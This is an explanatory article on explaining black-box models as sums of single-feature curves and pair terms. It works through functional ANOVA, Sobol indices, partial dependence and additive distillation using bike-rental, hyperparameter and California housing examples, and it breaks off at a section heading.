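# Explaining black-box models as sums of simple curves: functional decomposition and additive surrogate models

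## What it means to write a model as a sum of curves

Functional decomposition and additive surrogate modelling are two methods for explaining a black-box model, which is a trained model whose predictions are visible but whose workings are hidden or too complex to understand. It is typically a neural network, or a sum of a few hundred decision trees. Both methods describe the model as a sum of curves, one for each input feature. Each curve shows how much its feature adds to or subtracts from the prediction at each of the feature's values. When single curves are not enough, the sum can also include surfaces for pairs of features. Statisticians have fitted models of this form, called generalized additive models, directly to data since the 1980s. Using them to explain another model is more recent, and it raises two questions that a directly fitted model does not: how closely the sum matches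 the original model, and what a reader can conclude from the shape of a curve.

### One prediction, taken apart

A common test case is the record of the Capital Bikeshare system in Washington, D.C., which lists the number of bicycles rented in each hour of 2011 and 2012 together with the weather and the calendar. The average is 188.7 rentals an hour, according to *Disentangled Attribution Curves for Interpreting Random Forests and Boosted Trees* (2019). Suppose a model predicts 424 rentals for five o'clock on a warm, humid afternoon. With invented but plausible contributions, the prediction comes apart like this:

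189 (constant) + 220 (hour = 17) + 45 (temperature = 24 °C) − 30 (humidity = 80%) = 424

Each of the last three numbers is the height of a curve at one point. The 220 is the height of the hour curve at 17 on the horizontal axis. At three in the morning that height might be −170. The other two contributions would not change, so the prediction would be 34.

The rule that turns feature values into an output is the model's prediction function, $F$. The output is a number such as a rental count or, for a model that sorts cases into yes and no, usually the log-odds: the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. An additive model has the form

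$$G(x) = h_0 + h_1(x_1) + h_2(x_2) + \dots + h_p(x_p)$$

where $h_0$ is a constant and each $h_i$ is a shape function, the curve that gives one feature's contribution across its whole range. By convention every curve averages zero over the data, so that the constant carries the average prediction. Without some such rule one could add 50 to the whole hour curve, take 50 off the temperature curve, and change no prediction at all.

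### What two separate curves cannot hold

In an additive model, moving from 1 p.m. to 8 a.m. changes the prediction by the same amount on every day of the year, but commuting makes the actual difference between those hours depend on whether it is a working day. The table shows four invented predictions and the best approximation to them by the sum of a constant, an hour curve and a working-day curve, when all four cases are equally common.

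| Case | Model's prediction | Constant | Hour | Working day | Sum | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 a.m., working day | 480 | 300 | +40 | 0 | 340 | +140 |
| 1 p.m., working day | 120 | 300 | −40 | 0 | 260 | −140 |
| 8 a.m., day off | 200 | 300 | +40 | 0 | 340 | −140 |
| 1 p.m., day off | 400 | 300 | −40 | 0 | 260 | +140 |

No choice of separate curves can match all four predictions. The model's prediction is 360 higher at 8 a.m. than at 1 p.m. on a working day, and 200 lower on a day off. In any sum of separate curves, these two differences must be equal. They are 560 apart, so the errors in the four cells must total at least 560, and at least one cell must be wrong by 140 or more. The remainder in the last column is the interaction, the part of a prediction that no sum of functions of fewer features can express. The working-day curve is flat at zero, even though the model predicts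 a busy morning on working days and a quiet one on days off.

The heights depend on the data as well as the model. If working days make up two thirds of the records, the same averaging gives the hour curve heights of +87 and −87 instead of +40 and −40, even though every prediction in the table stays the same.

Models of the real data show much the same pattern. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) describes a neural network that predicts the logarithm of hourly rentals from ten features. The paper's importance score for working day is 0.09 for its own curve and 0.56 with its interactions included, second only to hour at 1.98. The rush-hour peaks disappear on non-working days. In *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022) found that working day had no effect by itself in a boosted-tree model but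 interacted strongly with hour. A reader who saw only the separate curves would conclude that working day doesn't matter.

How much accuracy this costs is visible in results from Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg (2021), whose paper *NODE-GAM* compares several additive models trained on the rental counts themselves. Their yardstick is the root mean square error, or RMSE: square each miss, average the squares, take the root. Lower is better, and the unit here is bicycles. Models with one curve per feature scored between 99.8 and 100.7. Two models that also had pair terms,

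$$G(x) = h_0 + \sum_i h_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} h_{ij}(x_i, x_j),$$

scored 49.8 and 50.1. The best model without any restriction on interactions reached 36.2, so pairs recover most of the loss but not all of it. Part of the rest may lie in triples: Hiabu and colleagues found that hour and temperature interact more strongly on days off, and *Function Trees* (2024) also reports a three-way interaction of hour, temperature and working day. More recently, on a different split of the data, *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) gives an RMSE of 55.36 for a tree-based additive model and 55.19 for a rival method that multiplies curves before adding them.

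Another remedy is to keep single curves but draw them separately for different parts of the data. *Effector* (2024), which presents a software package for this purpose, rates the hour feature at 122 rentals for importance and 96 for heterogeneity, a measure of how much individual effects differ from the average curve. When the package searches for ways to split the data, it splits by working day first. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) also finds that the interaction does not show in the overall hour curve but appears after a single split on working day.

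Adding pair terms can also change the single curves. Without them, three of the models in *NODE-GAM* show rentals rising as the temperature drops below about 11 °C. The temperature curve from the model with pairs has no such rise. Chang and colleagues find this curve more plausible, since colder weather leads few people to take up cycling. The single curves from that model, used alone, predict about as well as the others, with an RMSE of 100.7, so accuracy alone does not show which temperature curve is right.

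A function of ten features has 1,024 possible terms, from the constant up to one term containing all ten, and there are endless ways to divide the prediction among them. *Functional Decomposition*, a chapter in Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, gives the example of putting the number of shoes you own into one of the curves. The total is still exactly right if the largest interaction term absorbs the error. Functional ANOVA, a decomposition from statistics, adds conditions that leave only one answer. A sum limited to single-feature curves can't exactly reproduce a model with interactions. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) stress in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* that such a model has no unique additive explanation, and that different methods spread the interaction over the curves differently.

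### Splines and bagged trees

A spline is a chain of short polynomials, usually cubics, joined so that height, slope and curvature agree at every join. With enough pieces it could wriggle through every data point, so the fitting procedure puts a price on wiggliness. For a single feature it looks for the curve $h$ that makes

$$\sum_j \big(y_j - h(x_j)\big)^2 + \lambda \int h''(x)^2\,dx$$

as small as possible. The sum measures the misfit to the target values $y_j$, and the integral measures how sharply the curve bends along its length. A very large $\lambda$ forces a straight line; with $\lambda$ at zero the curve chases noise. Analysts commonly choose a value in between by cross-validation, which means scoring each candidate on data held out of the fit.

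Trees produce a different kind of curve, a step function. A small decision tree that uses only the hour splits the day at a few thresholds, say 7 and 10, and assigns one constant to each interval. Boosting adds more small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. If every tree uses a single feature, the hour curve is the sum of all the hour trees. A curve from a single fit depends a good deal on which records are in the data. Bagging reduces this dependence by repeating the fit on many resamples, drawn from the records with replacement, and averaging the resulting curves.

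Boosted-tree and spline curves often predict about equally well, but they differ where risk changes abruptly. Chang and colleagues also fitted intensive-care records containing the PF ratio, a measure of how well a patient's blood takes up oxygen. Staff rarely measure it in healthier patients, and the data preparation had filled the gaps with the average, 332, so many low-risk patients had exactly that value. The boosted-tree curve drops sharply there, while the spline dips broadly from about 300 to 600. Anyone looking for faults in the data would want to see the sharp drop. However, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) report in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* that tree curves can be slightly more jagged than splines, particularly where records are few, and that their flexibility lets them overfit a little.

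### Curves, importance scores and single cases

Many explanations give each feature only a single importance score. *GAMI-Net* (2020), which introduces a neural network with additive structure, reports an importance of 39.2% for hour in the bicycle data. The model's curve for hour has two peaks, around 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. The score doesn't reveal these peaks, but averaging the size of the curve's heights gives a score. Scores also depend on the method. In the neural network with ten features, working day ranks second by total effect but fourth by a score built on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among its contributors.

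Shapley values are better known as a local explanation, in which the SHAP method divides a single prediction among the features. A sum of curves is a global explanation, so two records with the same hour get the same contribution from the hour, whatever else differs between them. Hiabu and colleagues prove that in a widely used version of SHAP, a feature's share equals the height of its own curve plus half of every pair term it belongs to, a third of every triple, and so on. In the table above, 8 a.m. therefore receives 40 + 70 = 110 on a working day and 40 − 70 = −30 on a day off, values that are correct for their own cases but don't describe 8 a.m. in general.

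A feature's own effect and its share of an interaction can even cancel in its SHAP value. Hiabu and colleagues take the function $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, with both inputs scaled to mean zero and variance one and a correlation of 0.3. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -0.7$, the first feature contributes 0.4 through its own curve and −0.4 through its half of the interaction, so its SHAP value is zero. A user who saw only that value might well conclude that the feature had played no part. SHAP values do have the advantage of adding up exactly to the prediction they explain, whereas a sum of single-feature curves generally does not when the model contains interactions.

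### Computing the curves or training a student

One way to get the curves is to compute them from the model. The simplest calculation is partial dependence. We set the hour to 8 in every record, leave the other features unchanged, run the model on the altered records and average the predictions, then repeat this for each of the other hours. For the four cases in the table, the averages are 340 and 260, or +40 and −40 after subtracting the constant. With the 17,379 records of the full data set, a complete hour curve takes 417,096 predictions. Functional ANOVA also computes the curves from the model.

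The other route is to train an additive model to imitate the black box. The black box is then the teacher and the additive model its student, or surrogate. The teacher makes one prediction for each record, the analyst sets the true labels aside, and the student's curves are those that minimise

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(F(x^t) - G(x^t)\big)^2$$

over the $T$ records. This needs no access to the teacher's internals and no altered records. It differs from fitting an additive model to the true labels, as Chang and colleagues did, only in the column of numbers that the curves have to match. The difference decides what they describe: curves fitted to labels describe the data, and curves fitted to a teacher's outputs describe the teacher, mistakes included.

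Training a student model on a teacher's outputs is called distillation, though its use for explanation is older than the name. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained neural network and grows a decision tree from its outputs. Craven and Shavlik already wanted the tree to be faithful to the network, accurate and comprehensible. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil in 2006, and Hinton, Vinyals and Dean in 2015, instead trained small, fast models to replace large ones with little loss of accuracy, so their students didn't need to be readable. Later researchers returned to readable students, mostly trees and rules, and in 2018 Tan and colleagues added sums of curves in two versions: Student Additive Splines (SAS) and Student Bagged Additive Boosted Trees (SAT).

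### Fidelity and accuracy

We can judge a student by its fidelity, which is how closely it reproduces the teacher's outputs, or by its accuracy, which is how well it predicts the true labels on data not used in training. RMSE can measure either, depending on whether we compare the student's predictions with the teacher's or with the true labels. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) measures fidelity by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the teacher's predictions that the student reproduces.

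The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no predictions is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, though many papers multiply these values by 100. AUC depends only on order, so doubling every log-odds leaves it unchanged. Tan and colleagues measure fidelity to a classifier by the RMSE between the log-odds of teacher and student, which would change if the student's log-odds were doubled.

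An invented example shows how much fidelity and accuracy can differ. The teacher is a poor model that predicts too high in the quiet hours and too low in the busy ones.

| Hour | True rentals | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 a.m. | 20 | 120 | 110 | 30 |
| 8 a.m. | 400 | 300 | 310 | 390 |
| 1 p.m. | 200 | 300 | 290 | 210 |
| 5 p.m. | 450 | 350 | 360 | 440 |

Student A differs from the teacher by an RMSE of 10 and from the truth by 90, while student B differs from the teacher by 90 and from the truth by 10. B is better for forecasting, but A is better for finding out what is wrong with the teacher, because A's hour curve is too flat in the same way as the teacher's, and B's curve would hide this fault. Tan and colleagues saw a milder form of this in practice. On most of their data sets, students of a small, weak neural network matched their teacher more closely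 than students of a stronger network matched theirs, but tended to predict the true labels less well.

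## A two-input formula split into effects when inputs are independent

ANOVA stands for analysis of variance, a method that R. A. Fisher developed in the 1920s for field trials. Owen (2016), in *Sobol' Indices*, illustrates it with invented yields for four potato varieties under three fertilisers. The average yield is 123.0 kg. The third fertiliser adds 19.4 kg on average, and the second variety adds 5.4 kg. These numbers sum to 147.8 kg, but the plot with both yields 160.9 kg, and the 13.1 kg difference is the interaction. Functional ANOVA splits up a prediction function in the same way, except that its inputs can take a range of values instead of three or four.

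### Averages, then what is left over

The calculation starts from the prediction function $F$ and a probability distribution for its inputs. In this section the inputs are independent, so the value of one carries no information about the others. With two inputs the decomposition is

$$F(x_1,x_2) = f_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + f_{12}(x_1,x_2).$$

The constant $f_0$ is the mean prediction. Each main effect is the mean prediction at a given value of one input, minus the constant, and the interaction is whatever remains. Writing $E$ for the average over the input distribution,

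$$f_0 = E[F(X_1,X_2)], \qquad f_1(x_1) = E[F \mid X_1 = x_1] - f_0, \qquad f_2(x_2) = E[F \mid X_2 = x_2] - f_0,$$

$$f_{12}(x_1,x_2) = F(x_1,x_2) - f_0 - f_1(x_1) - f_2(x_2).$$

The recipe is the same for any set $u$ of inputs in a larger model. Hold those inputs at given values, average the prediction over all the others, and subtract the terms that belong to smaller sets within $u$:

$$f_u(x_u) = E[F(X) \mid X_u = x_u] - \sum_{v \subsetneq u} f_v(x_v).$$

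Terms built this way satisfy zero-mean conditions. Every term except the constant averages zero over each of its own inputs, whatever the values of its other inputs. For the interaction this means

$$E[f_{12}(x_1, X_2)] = 0 \text{ for every } x_1, \qquad E[f_{12}(X_1, x_2)] = 0 \text{ for every } x_2,$$

which is stricter than an overall average of zero. The four bicycle predictions in the previous section are a small example. The leftovers there were +140 and −140 at 8 a.m., and −140 and +140 at 1 p.m., so they cancel within each hour and also within each type of day.

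Only one decomposition meets these conditions. Suppose the terms of another decomposition, $F = a_0 + a_1 + a_2 + a_{12}$, also average zero in this way. If we average both sides over both inputs, everything on the right except $a_0$ vanishes, so $a_0$ is the mean prediction. If we average over $x_2$ alone, $a_2$ and $a_{12}$ vanish, which leaves $E[F \mid X_1 = x_1] = a_0 + a_1(x_1)$, so $a_1$ equals $f_1$. The same argument gives $a_2 = f_2$, so $a_{12}$ must equal $f_{12}$. We can no longer add a nonzero constant to one of the curves, because that curve would stop averaging zero.

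The conditions also make the terms orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different terms averages zero. For example, at a fixed $x_1$, $f_1(x_1)$ is a constant and $f_{12}$ averages zero over $x_2$, so their product does too. In any other pair, one term contains an input that the other lacks, and averaging over that input first again gives zero. This argument relies on independence, which means that $x_2$ has the same distribution at every value of $x_1$.

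Orthogonality is what connects the decomposition with variance. When we square $F - f_0$ and take the average, all the cross-products disappear and only the squares remain:

$$\mathrm{Var}(F) = V_1 + V_2 + V_{12}, \qquad V_u = E[f_u(X_u)^2].$$

In the bicycle example, the hour curve contributes 40² = 1,600 and the interaction contributes 140² = 19,600. Their sum, 21,200, is the variance of the four predictions.

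### One formula, two input ranges

Suppose $F = x_1 + 2x_1x_2$, where the inputs are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, so each has mean 0 and variance 1/3. The mean prediction is 0. At a fixed $x_1$, the product $2x_1x_2$ averages zero over $x_2$, so $f_1 = x_1$. At a fixed $x_2$, both terms average zero over $x_1$, so $f_2 = 0$. The remaining term, $2x_1x_2$, is the interaction. Its variance is 4 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 4/9, and the total variance is 1/3 + 4/9 = 7/9, so the interaction accounts for 4/7 of the total variance.

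The second input therefore has no main effect, although it can greatly change the prediction. As $x_2$ goes from −1 to 1, the prediction rises from −1 to 3 at $x_1 = 1$ and falls from 1 to −3 at $x_1 = -1$. Rises and falls of every size are equally common, so they cancel when averaged over $x_1$.

Now let both inputs be uniform between 0 and 1, with mean 1/2 and variance 1/12. The mean prediction becomes 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 = 1. At a fixed $x_1$ the average is $x_1 + x_1$, so $f_1 = 2x_1 - 1$. At a fixed $x_2$ it is $1/2 + x_2$, so $f_2 = x_2 - 1/2$. Subtracting all of this from the formula leaves

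$$2x_1x_2 - x_1 - x_2 + \tfrac12 = 2(x_1 - 0.5)(x_2 - 0.5).$$

| | Inputs from −1 to 1 | Inputs from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 1 |
| Main effect of $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $2x_1 - 1$ |
| Main effect of $x_2$ | 0 | $x_2 - 0.5$ |
| Interaction | $2x_1x_2$ | $2(x_1 - 0.5)(x_2 - 0.5)$ |
| Variance of the terms | 1/3, 0, 4/9 | 1/3, 1/12, 1/36 |
| Total variance | 7/9 | 4/9 |
| Share of the interaction | 4/7 (57%) | 1/16 (6%) |

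The predictions are the same on both ranges. At $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0.6$ the formula gives 1.76. This splits into 0 + 0.8 + 0 + 0.96 on the wide range and 1 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.06 on the narrow range.

Writing $m_1$ and $m_2$ for the means of the inputs makes it clear where the difference comes from:

$$f_1 = (1 + 2m_2)(x_1 - m_1), \qquad f_2 = 2m_1(x_2 - m_2), \qquad f_{12} = 2(x_1 - m_1)(x_2 - m_2).$$

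The slope of the second curve is twice the average of the *first* input, so the curve is flat when that average is zero. An analyst could go from one column of the table to the other without changing the model, by keeping only the quarter of the cases in which both inputs are positive. A curve from functional ANOVA is therefore hard to interpret unless the input distribution is reported with it. Park, Kong and Kim (2025), in *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model*, state that the decomposition depends on the choice of input distribution, and they use the distribution of the observed records.

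A pure product can have main effects. *Functional Decomposition* argues this with $x_1 x_2$ on positive inputs, where raising $x_1$ by one unit raises the output by 1 when $x_2 = 1$ and by 10 when $x_2 = 10$. The output always rises with $x_1$, so it is reasonable to say that $x_1$ has an effect of its own. A main effect of a product can also be zero. In an example from *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026), the term is $3x_1x_2$, $x_2$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the main effect of $x_1$ is zero. Splitting the cases by $x_2$ gives two lines, $3x_1$ and $-3x_1$.

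The decomposition also determines how closely an additive student can match the teacher. The interaction is orthogonal to every function of $x_1$ alone or $x_2$ alone, so the student's mean squared error against the teacher is always $V_{12}$ plus its error on the constant and the main effects. The smallest possible error is $V_{12}$, reached only when the student's curves are the main effects. On the wide range, the best student has an RMSE of 0.67 and reproduces 43% of the teacher's variance. On the narrow range, its RMSE is 0.17 and it reproduces 94%. With independent inputs and plenty of records, computing the main effects and training a flexible student by least squares should give the same curves.

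### First-order and total Sobol indices

Sobol indices turn the variances into importance scores. The first-order index of an input is the share of the variance that its main effect holds. The total index adds the share of every interaction that contains the input:

$$S_i = \frac{V_i}{\mathrm{Var}(F)}, \qquad S_i^{\text{tot}} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{Var}(F)} \sum_{u \ni i} V_u.$$

For the two versions of the formula the indices are:

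| Input | Range | First-order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | −1 to 1 | 3/7 = 0.43 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | −1 to 1 | 0 | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| $x_1$ | 0 to 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 13/16 = 0.81 |
| $x_2$ | 0 to 1 | 3/16 = 0.19 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

The first-order indices add up to 1 only if the function has no interactions. The total indices can add up to more than 1, because an interaction between two inputs counts towards both of them. Shapley values, in the version Owen describes for variances, divide each interaction equally among its inputs, so each input's value falls between its first-order and total indices.

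Dropping every input with a small first-order index would be a serious mistake on the wide range, because it would remove $x_2$. The total index is the safer guide. Sobol' (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, proves that freezing some inputs at fixed values gives an error, as a share of the variance, at least as large as their total index. If the values are chosen at random, the error is below three times that index with probability at least one half. In our formula, freezing $x_2$ at 0 on the wide range gives an error of 4/7. Freezing it at 1 gives 16/7, more than twice the error of always predicting the mean.

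No formula is necessary to estimate the indices. For the total index of $x_2$, we draw a random case, replace only $x_2$ with a fresh random value, run the model on both versions and square the difference between the predictions. Half the average of these squares is the variance of all the terms that contain $x_2$:

$$V_2^{\text{tot}} = \tfrac12\, E\big[(F(X_1,X_2) - F(X_1,X_2'))^2\big].$$

In the example the difference is $2X_1(X_2 - X_2')$. Its mean square on the wide range is 4 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 8/9, and half of that is 4/9, as in the table. For a first-order index, the analyst instead keeps $x_i$ and redraws all the other inputs, then averages the product of the two predictions and subtracts the squared mean. The same three model runs serve both indices of an input, and the analyst repeats them with new draws until the averages settle.

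### Partial dependence under independence

In the notation of this section, the partial dependence of the first of two inputs is

$$PD_1(a) = E[F(a, X_2)].$$

The main effect uses a different average, $E[F \mid X_1 = a]$, which covers only the cases in which $X_1$ really equals $a$. With independent inputs the two are the same, and the proof is short. Among the cases with $X_1 = a$, the prediction is $F(a, X_2)$, and by independence $X_2$ has the same distribution there as everywhere else. Hence

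$$E[F \mid X_1 = a] = E[F(a, X_2) \mid X_1 = a] = E[F(a,X_2)] = PD_1(a).$$

To centre the curve, we subtract its own average over $X_1$. This is the average of $F$ over independent draws of both inputs, in other words $f_0$. So

$$PD_1(a) - E[PD_1(X_1)] = E[F \mid X_1 = a] - f_0 = f_1(a).$$

The argument still holds when $X_2$ stands for a group of other inputs, as long as $X_1$ is independent of the group. The middle step fails when the inputs are correlated.

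This identity is useful because records with exactly the value $a$ may be rare or absent, while partial dependence uses every record at every value. On the range from 0 to 1, the partial dependence of $x_1$ is $2x_1$. Subtracting its average, 1, gives the centred main effect $2x_1 - 1$.

To isolate the interaction between two features, we have to subtract both main effects as well as the constant from their partial dependence. *Functional Decomposition* points out that the partial dependence of two features contains these terms too, so adding up all the partial dependence functions does not return the prediction. In our formula, the partial dependence of the pair is $F$ itself, so the interaction is $F - 2x_1 - (x_2 + 0.5) + 1 = 2(x_1 - 0.5)(x_2 - 0.5)$.

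### From sample statistics to black boxes

Statisticians developed this decomposition for purposes that had little to do with explaining models. *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution* (Hoeffding, 1948) studied U-statistics, which average a function over all groups of a few observations from a sample. Several rank correlations have this form. Here the independent inputs are the observations. The terms that each depend on one observation form a sum of independent quantities, which approaches a normal distribution as the sample grows. The interactions usually become negligible, so the whole statistic is approximately normal too.

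*The Jackknife Estimate of Variance* (Efron and Stein, 1981) used a similar decomposition to study the jackknife, a method that recomputes a statistic with one observation left out at a time and estimates its variance from the spread of the results. The paper proved that this estimate tends to be too high. The jackknife counts the variance of a term with $k$ observations $k$ times, just as a sum of total indices does, so any interaction raises the estimate.

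According to Owen, Ilya Sobol' also built this decomposition, in 1969, out of simple step functions while studying numerical integration. The sensitivity indices came later, in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (Sobol', 1990), which proved a decomposition theorem and gave a Monte Carlo algorithm for estimating the influence of any group of variables. The intended use was simulation, where an engineer wants to know which uncertain inputs to a computer program matter.

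Owen gives an example in which eight uncertain inputs determine the cost of flooding at a dyke. From 100,000 runs, the total indices for the cost are 0.48 for the river's maximum annual flow, 0.25 for the friction of its bed, 0.23 for the downstream water level and 0.17 for the height of the dyke. The length and width of the river stretch both have indices below 0.001, so an engineer could fix them at typical values. The eight indices add up to about 1.18. Since every interaction counts at least twice in that sum, interactions can account for at most about 18% of the variance.

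Stone (1994), in *The Use of Polynomial Splines and Their Tensor Products*, estimated the terms from data. If a function has $s$ derivatives and we approximate it by a sum of terms with at most $d$ inputs each, the error of the spline estimates shrinks in proportion to $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of records. The exponent depends on $d$ but not on the total number of inputs, which is a strong reason to keep the terms small. With $s = 2$, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 316 times as many records for single curves, 1,000 times as many with pairs, and ten million times as many for one unrestricted function of ten inputs.

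In 2001, Jerome Friedman proposed partial dependence in *Greedy Function Approximation* as a way to plot boosted-tree models. Giles Hooker applied the full functional ANOVA to black-box models in 2004.

### Which settings of an algorithm matter

An early application in machine learning concerned the training process rather than a finished predictor. Hyperparameters are the settings an engineer chooses before training, such as the number of trees or the learning rate. *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance* (Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2014) treats an algorithm's performance as a function of its hyperparameters and decomposes that function. Independence is easy to assume here because the analyst chooses the settings and can define them as independent and uniform over their allowed ranges.

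Training an algorithm at every combination of settings would take far too long. Hutter and colleagues therefore fit a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to the results of runs already completed by an automatic search, and decompose the forest. Each leaf of a tree covers a box of settings and predicts one number, so we can compute the averages exactly, without random sampling. Suppose a leaf predicts 2,000 and covers half the range of one setting and a quarter of the range of another. When we average over those two settings, the leaf contributes 2,000 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 250 at every value of a third setting that falls inside the box. Adding up the leaves' contributions at a given value gives the tree's average there.

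The curves describe the forest, so they describe the algorithm only as well as the forest approximates it. Hutter and colleagues checked this on Online LDA, an algorithm that finds topics in collections of text. They had results for all 288 combinations of three settings, and a forest fitted to 100 of these produced curves close to those computed from the complete grid. Batch size, the number of documents processed at a time, accounted for 65% of the variance in model quality. Its interaction with a setting that controls how quickly the algorithm forgets old documents accounted for another 18%, because the forgetting rate matters much more with small batches than with large ones. For running time, the forgetting rate accounted for 54% of the variance and batch size for 21%.

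They also analysed solvers for hard combinatorial problems, such as scheduling and checking the correctness of software. Main effects explained between 20% and 88% of the variation in performance, and pairwise effects explained up to 45%. The 88% was for the solver Spear on problems from bounded model checking, which searches a system for errors that can occur within a fixed number of steps. Almost all of the variation there was due to one setting, the rule for choosing which variable to try next. On a separate set of software verification problems, one rule was clearly the best, though the developer had no particular reason to expect much from it. The result helped him see how the important variables were encoded in those problems.

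A large share of variance is not always useful to know about, because much of the variance can come from configurations that nobody would choose. Hutter and colleagues repeated the analysis after replacing every result worse than the default configuration's with the default's result, so that only improvements counted. For Spear on the model-checking problems, the share of variance from main effects fell from 88% to 26%. For the commercial solver CPLEX on one set of problems, it fell from 55% to 5%, because the most influential settings were best left at their defaults. The importance of a setting depends on which differences in performance the analyst cares about, as well as on the algorithm.

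### Why the sum has to stop early

The largest case in the 2014 paper was Auto-WEKA, a system that chooses among many learning methods and has 768 hyperparameters. A function of $p$ inputs has $2^p$ terms, because each input is either in a term or not. For $p = 768$, the number of terms has 232 digits, and 294,528 of the terms involve exactly two inputs. On five data sets, Hutter and colleagues report only the three most important hyperparameters, and the choice of learning method alone explains between 31% and 58% of the variance.

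Computing time becomes a problem well before that. For CPLEX, which has 76 hyperparameters, computing the main effects on one set of problems took 143 seconds, and computing the pairs took about six hours. Higher terms are also estimated less precisely, because estimating them means subtracting all the lower ones, and the errors accumulate. Terms with three or more inputs are also hard to draw. Most methods therefore stop at pairs, including the one that Corona Guevara and Hu (2026) propose in *Structured Neural Chaos* for simulations that take a long time to run. In *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) try to avoid a fixed limit with a random search that adds inputs to existing terms one at a time, so it can find a few important higher terms without building all of them.

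Because the terms are orthogonal, the error from dropping some of them is easy to calculate. Sobol' proves that if we keep only terms of certain orders, the error is 1 minus the sum of their indices. One of his examples is a product of eight functions, two influential and six nearly flat, which has 255 terms besides the constant. The eight main effects account for about 78% of the variance and the 28 pairs for about 20%, so the other 219 terms account for only roughly 2%.

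Checking the total indices takes less computation, because there are only $p$ of them. Owen does this for a function of 500 inputs between 0 and 1, $1/(1 + \sum_j x_j/j!)$. The total indices add up to an estimated 1.005, so all the interactions together account for at most about half a percent of the variance, and a sum of 500 curves is nearly exact.

Such a result is not guaranteed, though. When a function is the product of ten independent inputs, each uniform between −1 and 1, the only nonzero term in its decomposition is the one that contains all ten, so a sum of one-input curves and two-input terms would reproduce none of its variance.

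## A house-price model with correlated inputs

An analyst can check whether single curves and pairs are enough to describe a black box without computing the whole decomposition. Giles Hooker's 2004 method scores any set of inputs by how much the model relies on their interaction. The score is the smallest mean squared error that a sum of functions can reach in approximating the model when each function leaves out at least one input in the set. To score hour and working day, for example, the sum may contain a function of hour and temperature and another of working day and humidity, but none that uses both hour and working day. A score of zero means that the two do not interact.

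With independent inputs, the score of a set is the total variance of all the functional ANOVA terms that contain the whole set. For two inputs it takes four runs of the model. Writing $z$ for all the other inputs, and $x_1'$ and $x_2'$ for fresh random values, let

$$D = F(x_1,x_2,z) - F(x_1',x_2,z) - F(x_1,x_2',z) + F(x_1',x_2',z).$$

Any term that lacks $x_1$ or $x_2$ cancels in $D$, and the score is a quarter of the average of $D^2$. For the previous section's formula, $x_1 + 2x_1x_2$ with inputs between −1 and 1, $D$ is $2(x_1-x_1')(x_2-x_2')$. The average of $D^2$ is 16/9, so the score is 4/9, which is the variance of the interaction.

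A set of features can never score higher than any of its subsets, because every term that contains the set also contains those subsets. Hooker's search therefore starts with small sets and tries a larger one only if all its subsets have passed. Ten features form 45 pairs and 120 triples. If hour, temperature and working day are the only features that interact, three pairs pass and only one triple is left to test. A network diagram can show the result, with lines connecting the features that interact.

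All this depends on mixing $x_1'$ from one case with $x_2$ and $z$ from another. The mixtures are as realistic as the original cases if the inputs are independent, but a mixture may describe something that doesn't exist if the inputs are correlated.

### Houses in the Pacific

The California housing data, a standard benchmark from the 1990 census, cover 20,640 small districts. The task is to predict each district's median house value from eight features, including the residents' median income, the age of the houses, latitude and longitude. California runs from north-west to south-east, so latitude and longitude have a correlation of about −0.92. San Francisco is at 37.8° N and 122.4° W, and San Diego is at 32.7° N and 117.2° W. To compute the partial dependence at San Diego's latitude, we combine that latitude with every longitude in the data, including San Francisco's, which gives a point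 in the Pacific. Likewise, combining San Francisco's latitude with San Diego's longitude gives a point in the Nevada desert.

The model returns a price for both places, but it is extrapolating, and nothing in the training data keeps the price reasonable. Here are the predictions of an invented model, in thousands of dollars, with the share of records in each part of the state:

| | West | East |
|---|---|---|
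| North | 300 (40% of records) | 100 (20%) |
| South | 700 (none, open sea) | 250 (40%) |

Since 40% of the records are in the west, the partial dependence is 0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 100 = 180 for the north and 0.4 × 700 + 0.6 × 250 = 430 for the south. Houses in the north therefore appear to be 250 cheaper. If the model had predicted 50 for the sea instead of 700, the partial dependence for the south would be 170 and houses in the north would appear to be 10 more expensive, even though the predictions for all the actual houses would be the same.

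Averaging only over actual records avoids locations in the sea, but it mixes the effect of latitude with that of longitude, because most northern houses in this example are western and all the southern ones are eastern. The northern average is then 233 and the southern one 250, a difference of 17. Only the east has both northern and southern houses, and there the northern ones are 150 cheaper.

### Weighting by the density of the data

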